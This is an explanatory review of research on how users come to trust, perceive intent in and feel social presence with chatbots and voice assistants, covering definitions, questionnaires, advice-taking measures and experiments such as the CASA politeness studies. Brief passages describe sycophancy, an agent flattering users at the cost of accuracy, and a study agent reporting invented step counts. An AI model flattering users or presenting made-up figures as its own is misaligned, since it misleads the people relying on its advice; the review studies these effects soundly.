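# Trust, perceived intent and social presence in conversational AI, and how closeness changes them

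## What are trust, perceived intent and social presence, and how are they measured?

Conversational agents are programs that hold a dialogue in text or speech. They include general chatbots, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and companion apps, which people use more for company than for information. Many users trust these programs, see motives behind their replies and feel that someone is there, even while they know they are talking to software. Researchers call these perceptions trust, perceived intent and social presence. The ideas are older than modern chatbots. Researchers took trust from work on organisations and industrial automation, social presence from work on telecommunications, and the study of perceived minds from social psychology. Many of the questionnaires now in use were first made for people to judge other people.

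Suppose a runner tells a chatbot that her knee hurts again and that she has a half-marathon on Sunday. The chatbot replies that she mentioned the same knee in March, that it took a month to settle then, and that she had better skip the race. She agrees and adds, "Thanks for looking out for me." Her readiness to give up a race she has trained and paid for on the chatbot's advice is trust. "Looking out for me" credits the chatbot with a motive, in this case a kind one, which is perceived intent. Her thanks are a weak sign of social presence, the sense of being with someone during an exchange, since people also say thank you out of habit. The chatbot is also an adaptive agent because it changes its behaviour to fit the user, here through memory and in other products through personalisation or an adjusted style.

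These perceptions can occur separately. A driver can rely on a navigation system without feeling that it is keeping them company. Many people think a shop's chatbot is trying to sell them something, and trust it less for that reason.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and so to have something to lose, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This definition separates trust from predictability, cooperation and risk-taking. Employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but they don't trust him with it. An employee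 may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Trust is also the willingness to take a risk, which is separate from actually taking it.

On this account, someone seems worth trusting when they are judged to have ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit in it, as when a mentor helps a protégé without having to. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Hanna's chatbot might strike her as knowledgeable about knees, as wishing her well, and as honest enough to tell her what she did not want to hear. The three judgements can differ. Sycophancy, an agent's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its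 answers less accurate or its advice worse, may well look like benevolence to the user, but it is a failure of integrity.

People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues hypothesised that, among people in organisations, integrity matters most to trust early in a relationship, and benevolence matters more as people see evidence of it. Their definition of trust covers only a party whom the trusting person sees as acting "with volition". Someone who sees no will in a chatbot could depend on it, as one depends on a bridge, but would not be trusting it in this sense.

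Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to machines, with autopilots, ship navigation and process plants in mind. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For automation, they replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Performance readily replaces ability, but purpose is an awkward substitute for benevolence because "automation lacks intentionality", as they put it, so any goodwill belongs to the designers. They added that people may still attribute motives to the machine itself once it takes on human traits such as speech, and a conversational agent works almost entirely by talking.

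In Lee and See's account, beliefs about an agent shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, such as following the agent's advice. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because it is more trouble than it is worth. A user with nobody else to ask may follow advice she has little faith in. The two definitions differ on whether trust is strictly an attitude or a willingness, but both place it before the act and require the user to have something at stake. In short, trust is a user's willingness to depend on an agent when the user has something to lose if the agent lets them down.

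Trust calibration is how well a user's trust matches how reliable the agent is. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See's review gives examples of the problems both can cause. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefit of having them. Trust can also fail to track differences in what the agent can do. With poor resolution, a large change in the agent's capabilities produces only a small change in trust. With low specificity, the user trusts all parts of the system equally. For example, Hanna trusts the chatbot about ligaments because she found it reliable on training plans.

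### The motives and minds that people see

Perceived intent is the set of goals and motives, good or bad, that a user sees behind an agent's behaviour. To an observer, it can look the same as the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player who says the program "wants" her bishop is taking that stance, usually without a view on whether the program really wants anything. Anthropomorphism is broader and means attributing any human characteristic, such as a gender, a temper or a motive, to something that is not human.

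Mind perception is judging how far something can think and how far it can feel. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) found that people judge minds along two dimensions, experience and agency, rather than the single one psychologists had generally assumed. It used 2,399 completed online surveys, in each of which a respondent compared all 78 pairs of 13 characters on one of 18 mental capacities. According to *Two dimensions of mind perception* in Science News, experience covers hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment and joy, while agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some studies of chatbots call agency "intelligence".

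Hanna's phrase "looking out for me" could refer to either dimension. She may mean that the chatbot keeps track of her knee and plans around it, or that it would be sorry to see her hurt. A researcher who asks her only whether the chatbot has a mind won't learn which she means.

### The sense of being with someone

John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie introduced social presence in 1976, in work that the British Post Office first funded to learn how customers regarded different media. They defined it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", along with the salience of the relationship (quoted in Harms and Biocca, 2004, *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*). They used it to compare media, and in their theory meeting in person has the most presence and written text the least. Later work treated social presence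 as something a person perceives rather than a property of the medium. *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, by Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, defines it as the "sense of being with another", without specifying what the other is.

The Networked Minds scale measures social presence with 36 statements that respondents rate after an exchange. The statements come in pairs, such as "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) noticed me". They cover awareness of each other, attention, understanding of messages, understanding of feelings, and how much each person's emotions and behaviour influence the other. Harms and Biocca tested the scale on 240 students, who spent about five minutes getting to know a stranger in person, by instant messenger or by video link. Awareness of the other person averaged 5.11 out of 7 in person and 4.51 through a medium, as theory predicts. Theory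 also predicts more social presence over video than over text, but the scores did not show this. Text even scored higher on understanding of feelings, 4.82 to 4.42. Harms and Biocca left open whether the scale is too insensitive or the theory is wrong about text. Most chatbots work in text, so the result is at least a reason not to assume that they lack social presence because they have no face.

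All the partners in that experiment were human, but Biocca and Harms (2003) also offered the scale for exchanges with artificially intelligent agents in *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2*.

### Familiarity, role framing and closeness

Studies often mix three things that need to be separated to understand how these perceptions change over time. Familiarity is how much contact a user has had with an agent, which can be measured in sessions, messages or weeks. Role framing is how the agent is presented to the user, for example as a tool or a companion. Relational closeness is the bond the user feels with the agent.

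People can become more familiar with a chatbot without feeling close to it. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) had 27 young Swedes and Norwegians use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks. By the end, some found it more natural to talk to, but none described a strong social bond. Participants who approached My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot forgave its imprecision. They chose these approaches themselves, so perhaps the more forgiving participants were those who wanted company. The sample was also small and drawn from the researchers' own networks, so the study cannot show how often familiarity grows without closeness.

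To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher would randomly assign people to few or many sessions and keep the agent's introduction, manner and quality of advice the same. Keeping the quality of advice the same is hard if the agent has memory, because it learns more about the user in each session and its advice may improve. A rise in trust may then only show that users' trust is well calibrated to the advice. To prevent this, the researcher has to switch the memory off or fix the quality of the advice in advance. People who dislike an agent also tend to stop using it, so a survey of long-standing users will make contact look better for trust than it is.

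Role framing is easier to test because two groups can meet the same agent, with the same script and number of sessions, and differ only in how the agent is introduced.

Closeness is difficult to manipulate because researchers can assign only its likely causes, not the feeling itself. One likely cause is relationship-seeking, which is behaviour by the agent that invites a bond, such as expressing feelings, claiming lived experience or showing personal interest. Another is self-disclosure, the user's sharing of personal information with the agent, which the agent can prompt or not prompt. Researchers hold contact, introduction and accuracy equal, then measure whether closeness changed and whether trust changed with it. Even if both rise, closeness may not have caused the rise in trust. A warm manner might raise closeness and also raise trust directly, for example by making the agent seem more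 competent.

### Questionnaires

Some trust scales measure a general disposition to trust and others measure trust in a particular agent, so readers have to check which kind a study used. The psychologist Julian Rotter's 1967 scale measures the general disposition, with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". Hanna's answers would show how much she trusts people in general, not how much she trusts the chatbot. Scales of the second kind name the agent, as in "I can rely on Siri".

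For a long time, nearly every laboratory wrote its own questionnaire. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025) report in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* that 81 studies from one conference series between 2013 and 2018 used 89 questionnaires to measure 189 supposedly different constructs, and that 76 per cent of the questionnaires appeared in only one paper each. "Bonding", "friendship", "feeling of closeness", "rapport" and "intimacy" each had their own measure. More than 120 researchers then worked on a common questionnaire, the ASAQ. It covers 19 constructs with 90 statements, or 24 in a short version, and respondents rate each statement from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The trust statements are that the agent "always gives good advice", that it "acts truthfully" and that "I can rely on" it. The social presence statements include "[The agent] is a social entity". Those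 for intentionality include "[The agent] can make its own decision" and the reverse-scored statement that it "has no clue of what it is doing".

To give later users scores to compare theirs with, Fitrianie and colleagues had 1,066 people watch videos of 29 agents, some real, some fictional and a few living. These are the mean scores for seven of the agents, each rated by 36 to 39 people.

| Agent | Trust | Intentionality | Social presence |
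|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 1.17 | 0.79 | −0.99 |
| Alexa | 1.01 | 0.61 | −0.77 |
| Deep Blue (chess computer) | 1.18 | 1.54 | −1.21 |
| HAL 9000 (film computer) | 0.41 | 1.80 | −0.26 |
| Samantha (AI companion in the film *Her*) | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Paro (robot seal for therapy) | −0.04 | −0.66 | 0.23 |
| A dog | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Raters trusted the voice assistants but rated them low on social presence. Paro and the dog scored higher on social presence than on trust, though several of those scores are too close to zero to support firm conclusions. HAL, which kills most of its crew, scored highest on intentionality but only modestly on trust, a reminder that perceiving intent differs from perceiving good intent.

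The trust statements in the table touch on ability and integrity but not on benevolence, and they mention no stake. A robot seal may score low on trust only because it doesn't give advice. The intentionality statement "Knows what it is doing" could describe competence, and none of the intentionality statements separates a kind motive from a selfish one. The raters were watching somebody else's conversation, and none of the 29 agents is a chatbot built on a large language model; the closest is Samantha. The statements within each scale are only moderately consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to the statements in a scale rise and fall together, is 0.67 for both trust and social presence and 0.70 for intentionality. Fitrianie and colleagues also deliberately did not test whether the instrument can detect change in the same person over time, an ability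 that any study of a growing relationship needs.

Many researchers measure closeness with the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which Arthur Aron, Elaine Aron and Danny Smollan published in 1992. Its single item shows seven pairs of circles, ranging from barely touching to almost wholly overlapping. One circle in each pair stands for the respondent and the other for her partner, and she picks the pair that best depicts the relationship. The scale takes seconds to complete, and it suits software because its wording doesn't assume that the partner has feelings. The overlap is harder to interpret when the partner is a program that stores the user's history and copies her style. She might choose nearly merged circles because she feels close to the program, or because she recognises so much of herself in it.

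### Advice-taking tasks

Reliance calls for watching what people do. In the usual task a participant estimates some quantity, sees the agent's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she travelled:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Hanna first thinks her knee needs 2 weeks of rest. The chatbot recommends 6, and she settles on 5. Her weight of advice is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a score of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. If she had moved away from the advice, to 1 week, her score would be −0.25.

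The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it doesn't measure cases where the advice only makes a user more confident. When the advice and first estimate are close, a small revision can produce a very large score. People also revise their estimates when they simply think again, so careful experiments include a group that gets a second try without advice. When the answer is a choice rather than a number, researchers count how often participants who disagreed with the agent switch to its answer.

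Nor does the score reveal whether 0.75 was wise. That depends on how good the agent is. If the user's errors and the agent's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight that makes the final answer most accurate on average is

best weight = U² ÷ (U² + A²)

where U is the typical size of the user's error and A the typical size of the agent's. If Hanna is usually off by 2 weeks and the chatbot by 1, the best weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, and her 0.75 is about right. If the chatbot is no better than she is, the best weight is 0.5 and she leaned on it too much. The same behaviour can thus be well calibrated with one agent and overreliant with another, and telling them apart takes many questions with known answers. Laboratories therefore favour questions that have a correct answer on file and pay for accuracy to create some stake. A knee has no answer on file, and the stake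 there is the knee.

### What self-reports cannot show

Self-reports record what users are able and willing to say about an agent, usually after the fact. They cannot establish whether users will act on its advice. In an experiment that Lee and See review, people were more likely to leave an automated aid unused than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. Conversely, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bots of Persuasion* that people rated pessimistic charity chatbots less trustworthy but tended to donate more after talking to them. Self-reports are also a poor guide to reactions that users do not endorse. One participant in the study by Landerberg and colleagues called her politeness to My AI "almost instinct", and someone who is polite by instinct may sincerely deny on a questionnaire that she was dealing with anyone.

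Scales made for judging people can also become ambiguous when researchers use them to rate a program. "(My partner) could tell how I felt" is clear when the partner is a friend. When it is a chatbot, a user may take the statement to mean that the program labelled her mood correctly or that it sympathised, or she may think it makes no sense to say this of a program. "Acts truthfully" can mean "does not lie" of a person and "is usually accurate" of software. A user who says that she trusts the agent may be thinking of the company that runs it.

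Psychometricians, who study how tests work, put the problem in terms of a simple model:

answer = baseline + (loading × perception) + noise

The perception is what the researcher wants to measure, such as felt presence. The loading is how strongly a given statement reflects that perception, and the baseline is where answers start when the perception is at zero. Average scores for people and programs are comparable only if the baseline and loading are the same for both, which is called measurement invariance. For example, Hanna might feel equally accompanied by a friend and by her chatbot, but believe that programs cannot tell how anyone feels. On a statement about whether the other can tell how she feels, she gives the friend a 6 and the chatbot a 3. The three-point gap comes entirely from her belief about programs. It is safer to compare one chatbot with another, or to follow one chatbot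 over several weeks, as long as people don't start to read the statements differently as they get used to it.

Behavioural measures of trust have this problem too. Lee and See describe an experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was another operator. The automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought they came across as untrustworthy were more willing to hand control to the supposed human, but there was no such effect with the machine. Trust in the partner was a better predictor of the decision to hand over control when participants believed the partner was a machine.

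## Why do people respond to a program as if someone were there?

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a chatbot that could hold a conversation without understanding it. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' words as questions. One user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and ELIZA replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" The program had found a keyword, swapped "my" for "your" and filled in a template.

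Weizenbaum reported that users soon credited ELIZA with understanding and motives. He later wrote that even short exposures could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", and he supposed that users unconsciously took the program's questions as a sign of interest in them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described behavior that seemed less delusional. Some users tried to trick the program into talking nonsense, but many more avoided questions that would confuse it, so they must have had some idea of its weak spots. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought her father had mistaken need for stupidity, because a person with feelings to unload may settle for anything that replies. Researchers still debate whether people respond socially before they have thought about it, knowingly play along, or see someone there because they want someone there.

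### Computers as social actors

In *The Media Equation*, Stanford communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass (1996) drew on 35 studies to argue that people automatically treat computers and television much as they treat real people and places. They wrote that technology experts do this as well as children and novices, and that most people do not recognise the habit in themselves. They argued that the brain evolved to accept what seems real as real by default, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can remind themselves that they are facing a machine, but this takes effort, and they tend to stop when they are tired or busy.

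Reeves and Nass tell a story about Shari Lewis, a ventriloquist who took her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet gave its opinion, a senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" Nobody in the room laughed right away. The senator did not believe the puppet was alive, so Reeves and Nass refused to call such responses anthropomorphism, a word they kept for the mistaken belief that an object is human.

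Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called the process mindless, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In a mindless response, a familiar cue calls up a familiar script, and the person stops noticing whatever doesn't fit it. On this view, a computer can set off the script for dealing with people just by using words, basing its replies on what the user did, and doing a job that people usually do, such as teaching. The account is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

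Nass and his collaborators tested whether people respond to computers as they do to other people by taking findings about how people treat each other and replacing one of the people with a computer. American participants did more work for a computer that had helped them than for a different one. Japanese participants also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand. Participants rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice. In another experiment, flattery from a computer pleased people as much as praise they believed to be sincere.

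### The politeness experiment

People tend to judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks how it went than when someone else asks. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers*, tested whether this holds when the teacher is a computer. They had first published the finding in 1994, and it became the standard example of CASA.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates, all experienced computer users, took part in what they thought was a tutoring session. They all read the same 20 facts about American culture, such as that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and rated how much they knew about each. The instructions had told them that the computer would choose the facts from a set of 1,000 to suit what each student already knew. The students then answered 12 multiple-choice questions that had no correct answers, such as what percentage of Americans marry their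 high school prom date. The computer told every student that the same 8 answers were right. With each result it also displayed praise for its own teaching, such as that it had "performed extremely well", to make it obvious what a polite response would be.

The students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "warm". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, a second on an identical computer in the next room, and a third on paper. The researchers removed nearly everything else that might have seemed human. The program had no face or sound, and it called itself "this computer", never "I".

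Students who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it 5.6 on average, while those who answered on a computer next door rated it 4.5. Those who answered on paper also gave lower ratings. Ratings given on the teaching computer varied less between students, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies, since honest opinions differ more than polite ones. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same pattern with a computer that spoke.

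Politeness to the programmers would not explain the gap, because the same people would read the answers from either machine. Participants in Nass's experiments also firmly denied having treated the computer socially, and he counted the denials in the theory's favour. But the experiment had only ten people in each group, and which computer the students answered on accounted for over a third of the variation in their scores. That is a very large effect, and small studies that find an effect tend to overstate its size.

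### The effect disappears on desktop computers

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts and left out only the paper group. The average score was 5.7 on both the teaching computer and the one next door, and the answers varied about equally in both groups. With groups of that size, she could have missed a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but she found nothing like the original effect.

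Heyselaar proposes that people stop responding socially to machines once they are used to them. The Stanford students knew e-mail and word processing, but a computer that assessed them and praised itself was new to them. She notes that other researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot in 2016 and Alexa, but none to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. These examples may not fit her explanation, since a text chatbot was probably no more familiar in 2003 than a talking navigation system was in 2005, and most people in 2021 had never dealt with a robot. The experiment did not vary familiarity, so it did not test this explanation directly.

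She also suggests that participants may have been polite to both computers because people now assume that computers are connected, and so felt that the first would "hear" what they typed into the second. The scores fit this explanation, since both groups scored about the same as the polite group in the original study, rather than the blunter group's 4.5. But the match is only weak evidence, because Dutch students in the 2020s may be more generous than Californian students in the 1990s. A rerun that told participants whether the two machines shared data would test this.

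If familiarity did end the effect, the evolutionary explanation needs changing, because thirty years is far too short for the brain to evolve. People would have had to learn that desktop computers don't need manners, and they could learn the same about chatbots. Heyselaar expects this might take a single generation. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a more recent paper, draws the opposite short-term conclusion from the same idea. It predicts that CASA will apply to language models because they are still emerging and give off stronger social cues than desktop computers did.

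### Manners towards language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-computer experiment with a language model. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) is the closest test. It had 1,684 people do a series of text tasks with a conversational AI system, which was randomly shown with no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Participants became less polite as they went on, and did so faster than people in an existing set of conversations between humans, though their politeness briefly recovered at the start of a second task. Those who saw a human-like picture stayed polite for longer. A picture doesn't make a program more able to appreciate politeness, so this is the sort of response CASA predicts.

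The same experiment offers only weak support for the familiarity explanation. People did become less polite within a session, but daily AI users were, if anything, slightly more polite than others once the analysis adjusted for differences such as age. Lazebnik and colleagues did not assign how often people used AI, however, and people who enjoy chatbots' company may both use them more and be nicer to them.

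Records of ordinary use mostly show people being curt. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt in 81.5 per cent, neutral in 11.6 per cent and polite in 5.6 per cent. Blunt here means a bare request with no softening, which would also describe many messages between friendly colleagues, and the paper gives no comparable figures for conversations between people. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), a smaller study of chat logs, found that users seldom said "please" in their first message, used it much more soon afterwards, and then dropped it again. They typically said thanks at the end. The paper suggests that people begin as if typing into a search engine and start writing more as they would to a person once the replies arrive. The pattern could equally arise because people paste the task into their first message and use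 later ones to ask for fixes.

### Mindless response or attribution

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of when people see something human in a machine, a pet or a god. In their theory, much depends on the person, whereas CASA is about what a machine has to do to set off a social script.

The theory starts with the knowledge that comes to mind most easily. Everyone knows firsthand what it is like to be human, so people use that knowledge to guess why something behaved as it did. Someone who knows how language models work can correct this first guess if she makes the effort. People also need to predict and control what is around them, and a puzzling thing is easier to predict when they treat it as if it had goals. The intentional stance is useful for the same reason. A chatbot that behaves erratically should therefore seem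 more human than one that behaves predictably. Finally, people need company, and those who lack it should be quicker to find it in a program. Hanna, who thanked her chatbot for looking out for her, might do so more readily in a month when her running friends are away.

These ideas overlap with CASA more than you would expect from their labels. In the three-factor theory, people's first guess that a program is like a human can be quick and unreflective, and only correcting it takes effort. The contrast is sharper between a wholly mindless response and a considered judgement that the program has human qualities, and these lead to different predictions.

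| What differs between groups | If the response is mindless | If people judge that the program has human qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they hear that the same scripted partner is a person or a program | Little difference in behaviour | More social behaviour towards the supposed person |
| Whether a second task takes up their attention | Busy people respond more socially | Busy people respond less socially |
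| Whether they know how the program works | Little difference | People who know respond less |
| What they say about their own behaviour | They deny that it is social | Their answers match what they do |

How people treat a program depends a good deal on whether they think it is a person. In Schechtman's laboratory experiment, participants typed to a computer that gave scripted replies, and those who believed they were typing to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship. The result also holds with a modern system. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 people interacted with GPT-4, labelled either "AI" or "Alex", a supposed human. People who thought they were dealing with an AI used more demanding language and showed less positive feeling. Afterwards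 they also judged an unrelated person's work somewhat more harshly, so the manners people use with software may carry over to other people.

Even moral rules shift slightly when a language model makes a choice instead of a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. Participants considered the same split most appropriate whether a person or a language model acting for a person made it, but overall they judged the language model's choices less appropriate.

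Research on attention gives CASA better support. The communication researcher Eun-Ju Lee reported in 2010 that people liked a flattering computer more than one that made generic comments, but were also more suspicious of what it told them and more likely to dismiss its answers. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time, evidently because it took some thought. Reeves and Nass would expect this, and so would Epley and his colleagues, since a busy person doesn't correct her first guess.

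The evidence on knowledge and self-reports is thinner. Nass chose experienced users so that ignorance couldn't explain their politeness, and they were polite anyway. But their experience was in typing letters, which may not have taught them anything about what could offend a tutoring program. Their denials are consistent with either a mindless response or ordinary embarrassment.

The experiments with labels rule out the strongest claim in *The Media Equation*, that dealing with a computer is fundamentally like dealing with a person. A program may still draw some social behaviour from people, though less than a person would, and more from people who are busy. The label experiments do not rule this out, because they compare a supposed person with a program, whereas the politeness study compared one program with another.

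### Voice and the word "I"

Designers can make an agent seem more present by giving it a voice, a way of referring to itself, well-timed replies or a body. People may or may not trust it more as a result. Some of these features are not evidence of how good the agent is, so they give users no good reason to trust it more.

Speech has the clearest effect. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States, aged 18 to 90, use a mock language model online. Some only read its answers, while others also heard them spoken. Adding speech made the system seem more human-like and led people to rate its information as more accurate, although hearing information doesn't make it more accurate. These ratings measure perceived ability, not trust itself. Because the study compared text with text plus speech, part of the effect may come from receiving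 the same information twice.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, varied the same features and compared 1,530 adults from four generations. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, found the system less competent, less human-like and less conscious than older people did, and trusted it less. This is some evidence against the idea that everyone responds to machines in the same automatic way, although questionnaires may miss automatic responses. But speech affected Generation Z at least as much as older people. If familiarity weakened this effect, it should have done so first for people who grew up with talking phones. Less trust also did not always mean more checking. Baby boomers were the most likely to verify answers about medication and illness elsewhere, and Generation Z was the most likely to verify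 answers about cooking.

The word "I" has much less effect. In the 2024 experiment, some participants read answers in which the system called itself "I", and others read answers that called it "the system". The pronoun raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in just one of the contexts tested, and Cohn and colleagues found no general effect in the 2026 data. People responded socially to the tutor in the politeness experiment even though it called itself "this computer", so a first-person pronoun seems unnecessary for a social response. It also seems to do little to increase trust, perhaps because nearly every chatbot now uses it and people don't notice it.

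In *Testing a theoretical model of trust in human-machine communication*, Lee and Sun (2023) assigned 229 people to talk to Siri, with an American male or female voice, on either a practical task or a social one. The voice's gender made no difference. Somewhat surprisingly, people reported more emotional significance after the practical tasks. Those who felt more social presence also trusted Siri more, on all five aspects of trust in the questionnaire: reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment.

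Lee and Sun interpret this with a model in which feelings about the exchange raise presence and presence raises trust. But they varied the voice and the task, not presence itself. Someone who already trusts Siri may relax and feel more accompanied, and someone who had a good day with it may rate everything highly. Counting personal attachment as trust is also odd if the aim is to test whether trust goes with a feeling of company. A better test would raise presence while keeping the answers the same, and Cohn's experiments come closer to that. Neither Lee and Sun's study nor Cohn's experiments show whether the advantage of speech lasts, though a four-week trial of ChatGPT did vary voice mode.

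### Timely and relevant replies

ELIZA had no voice or face, and it made its impression by replying at once and reusing the user's own words. Modern agents do this far better. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) proposes that a system that mirrors the way a user writes gives an impression of mutual responsiveness, and that this leads to closeness and trust even though no mental state lies behind the mirroring. It also notes that users judge polite systems more trustworthy.

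Unlike a voice, a relevant reply is some evidence that the agent has processed the question properly, so it gives the user a real reason to expect a good answer. The evidence isn't very strong, since ELIZA could seem relevant just by matching keywords and reusing the user's own words. A fluent language model's wrong answers are usually just as relevant as its right ones.

Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026), in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, put an agent and human beings in the same role, which gives an unusual chance to see what steady replies do. They recruited 280 students in Lausanne for a six-month trial built around a step-counting app. For the middle three months, some students exercised alone, some had another student as a partner, and the rest had Alex, an agent running on GPT-4o that always presented itself as an AI. Partners could see each other's progress and chat. Alex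 answered whenever the student wrote, and if a day passed without a message, it sent one at 1 p.m. that mentioned the student's steps. It also reported steps of its own, which the language model made up each hour to pose a suitable challenge.

Students with Alex felt less social presence than those with a human partner, by about one point on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had predicted they would feel more. But they reported a stronger bond. On statements such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me", they averaged between about 4.0 and 4.5, while students with a human partner averaged between 2.5 and 2.7.

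The interviews suggest that this was because the bond depended on the messages, while presence depended on believing that a person was at the other end, much as in the experiments with labels. The human partners were strangers, and some pairs never exchanged a word. One student said they had written at length and felt rejected when the replies were curt. It's hard to feel appreciated by a partner who doesn't write, but that partner is still a person out walking somewhere. Alex wrote kindly and on time, but students knew that nobody was there. One student paired with it said, "there isn't a person walking in front of me."

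The bond did not lead students to walk more, either. The only statistically reliable difference in steps between two groups was that students with human partners walked more than students whose Alex looked like a cyborg. The study did not measure trust itself, and only about 95 of the students with partners filled in all three monthly questionnaires. Silacci and colleagues report two p-values for the overall difference in presence, .059 in the text and .018 in a table, which fall on either side of the usual .05 threshold. The difference in bond is much larger and more reliable, though it may be due as much to the human partners' silence as to Alex.

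### A face or a body

Alex came in two versions, a human figure with an "AI" label on its hoodie and a cyborg with robotic parts. Students reported about the same bond with either version. In interviews, some students with the human figure said it resembled them, which nobody said of the cyborg, but many said that looks had come to matter less and that they judged Alex by how it wrote. In the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, a face did make people stay polite for longer, but the session was much shorter than the three months students spent with Alex, and being polite to a program is different from trusting it.

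A robot's physical body doesn't guarantee that people will treat it considerately. *One size fits all* used an existing task that measures small acts of consideration, in which a participant picks an object from a set and can either leave the next chooser a real choice or take it away. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards each other, even when the task was adapted to suit robots.

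A body might mean more to people who already have a close relationship with an agent. In *If I Can See You*, Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026) asked 17 users of AI companions to keep a photo diary for three weeks and imagine seeing their companion through mixed-reality glasses, in their kitchen or on the bus. The participants expected the companion to feel more present and supportive, but also to intrude and to make a private relationship visible to others. Some liked imagining the companion for themselves, which a fixed appearance would spoil. Because the participants only imagined these encounters, the study shows what such users hope for and fear, not how much they would trust the companion if they actually saw it.

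### When seeming human backfires

Cues can also lower trust, particularly when they imply something that users know is false. Alex's invented step counts were meant to make it seem like a fellow exerciser. Some students found them a useful benchmark, but others dismissed them as arbitrary and had trouble feeling that they were competing with anyone. Friendly check-ins could also lower trust. When a message urged a student to walk after she had told Alex she couldn't, or arrived in the middle of exams, it showed how little Alex understood of her day. Students said that repetitive messages and badly timed reminders reduced their trust.

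Politeness also carries some risk. In *Exploring how politeness impacts the user experience of chatbots*, 39 people tried three mood-recording chatbots that differed in politeness. Politeness could seem caring and encouraging, but it also made the experience worse for some of them. In Lee's experiment, flattery made people like the computer but doubt its answers.

Someone who seems present can also seem to judge, which can discourage self-disclosure. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to please and impress an interviewer they took for a human than they did with a computer interviewer. People trying to make a good impression are likely to leave out what would spoil it. *It's only a computer* (2014) therefore argued that people in clinical interviews would be less afraid to disclose things about themselves to an automated virtual interviewer, and would do less to manage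 the impression they made. Making such an interviewer more lifelike may bring that fear back.

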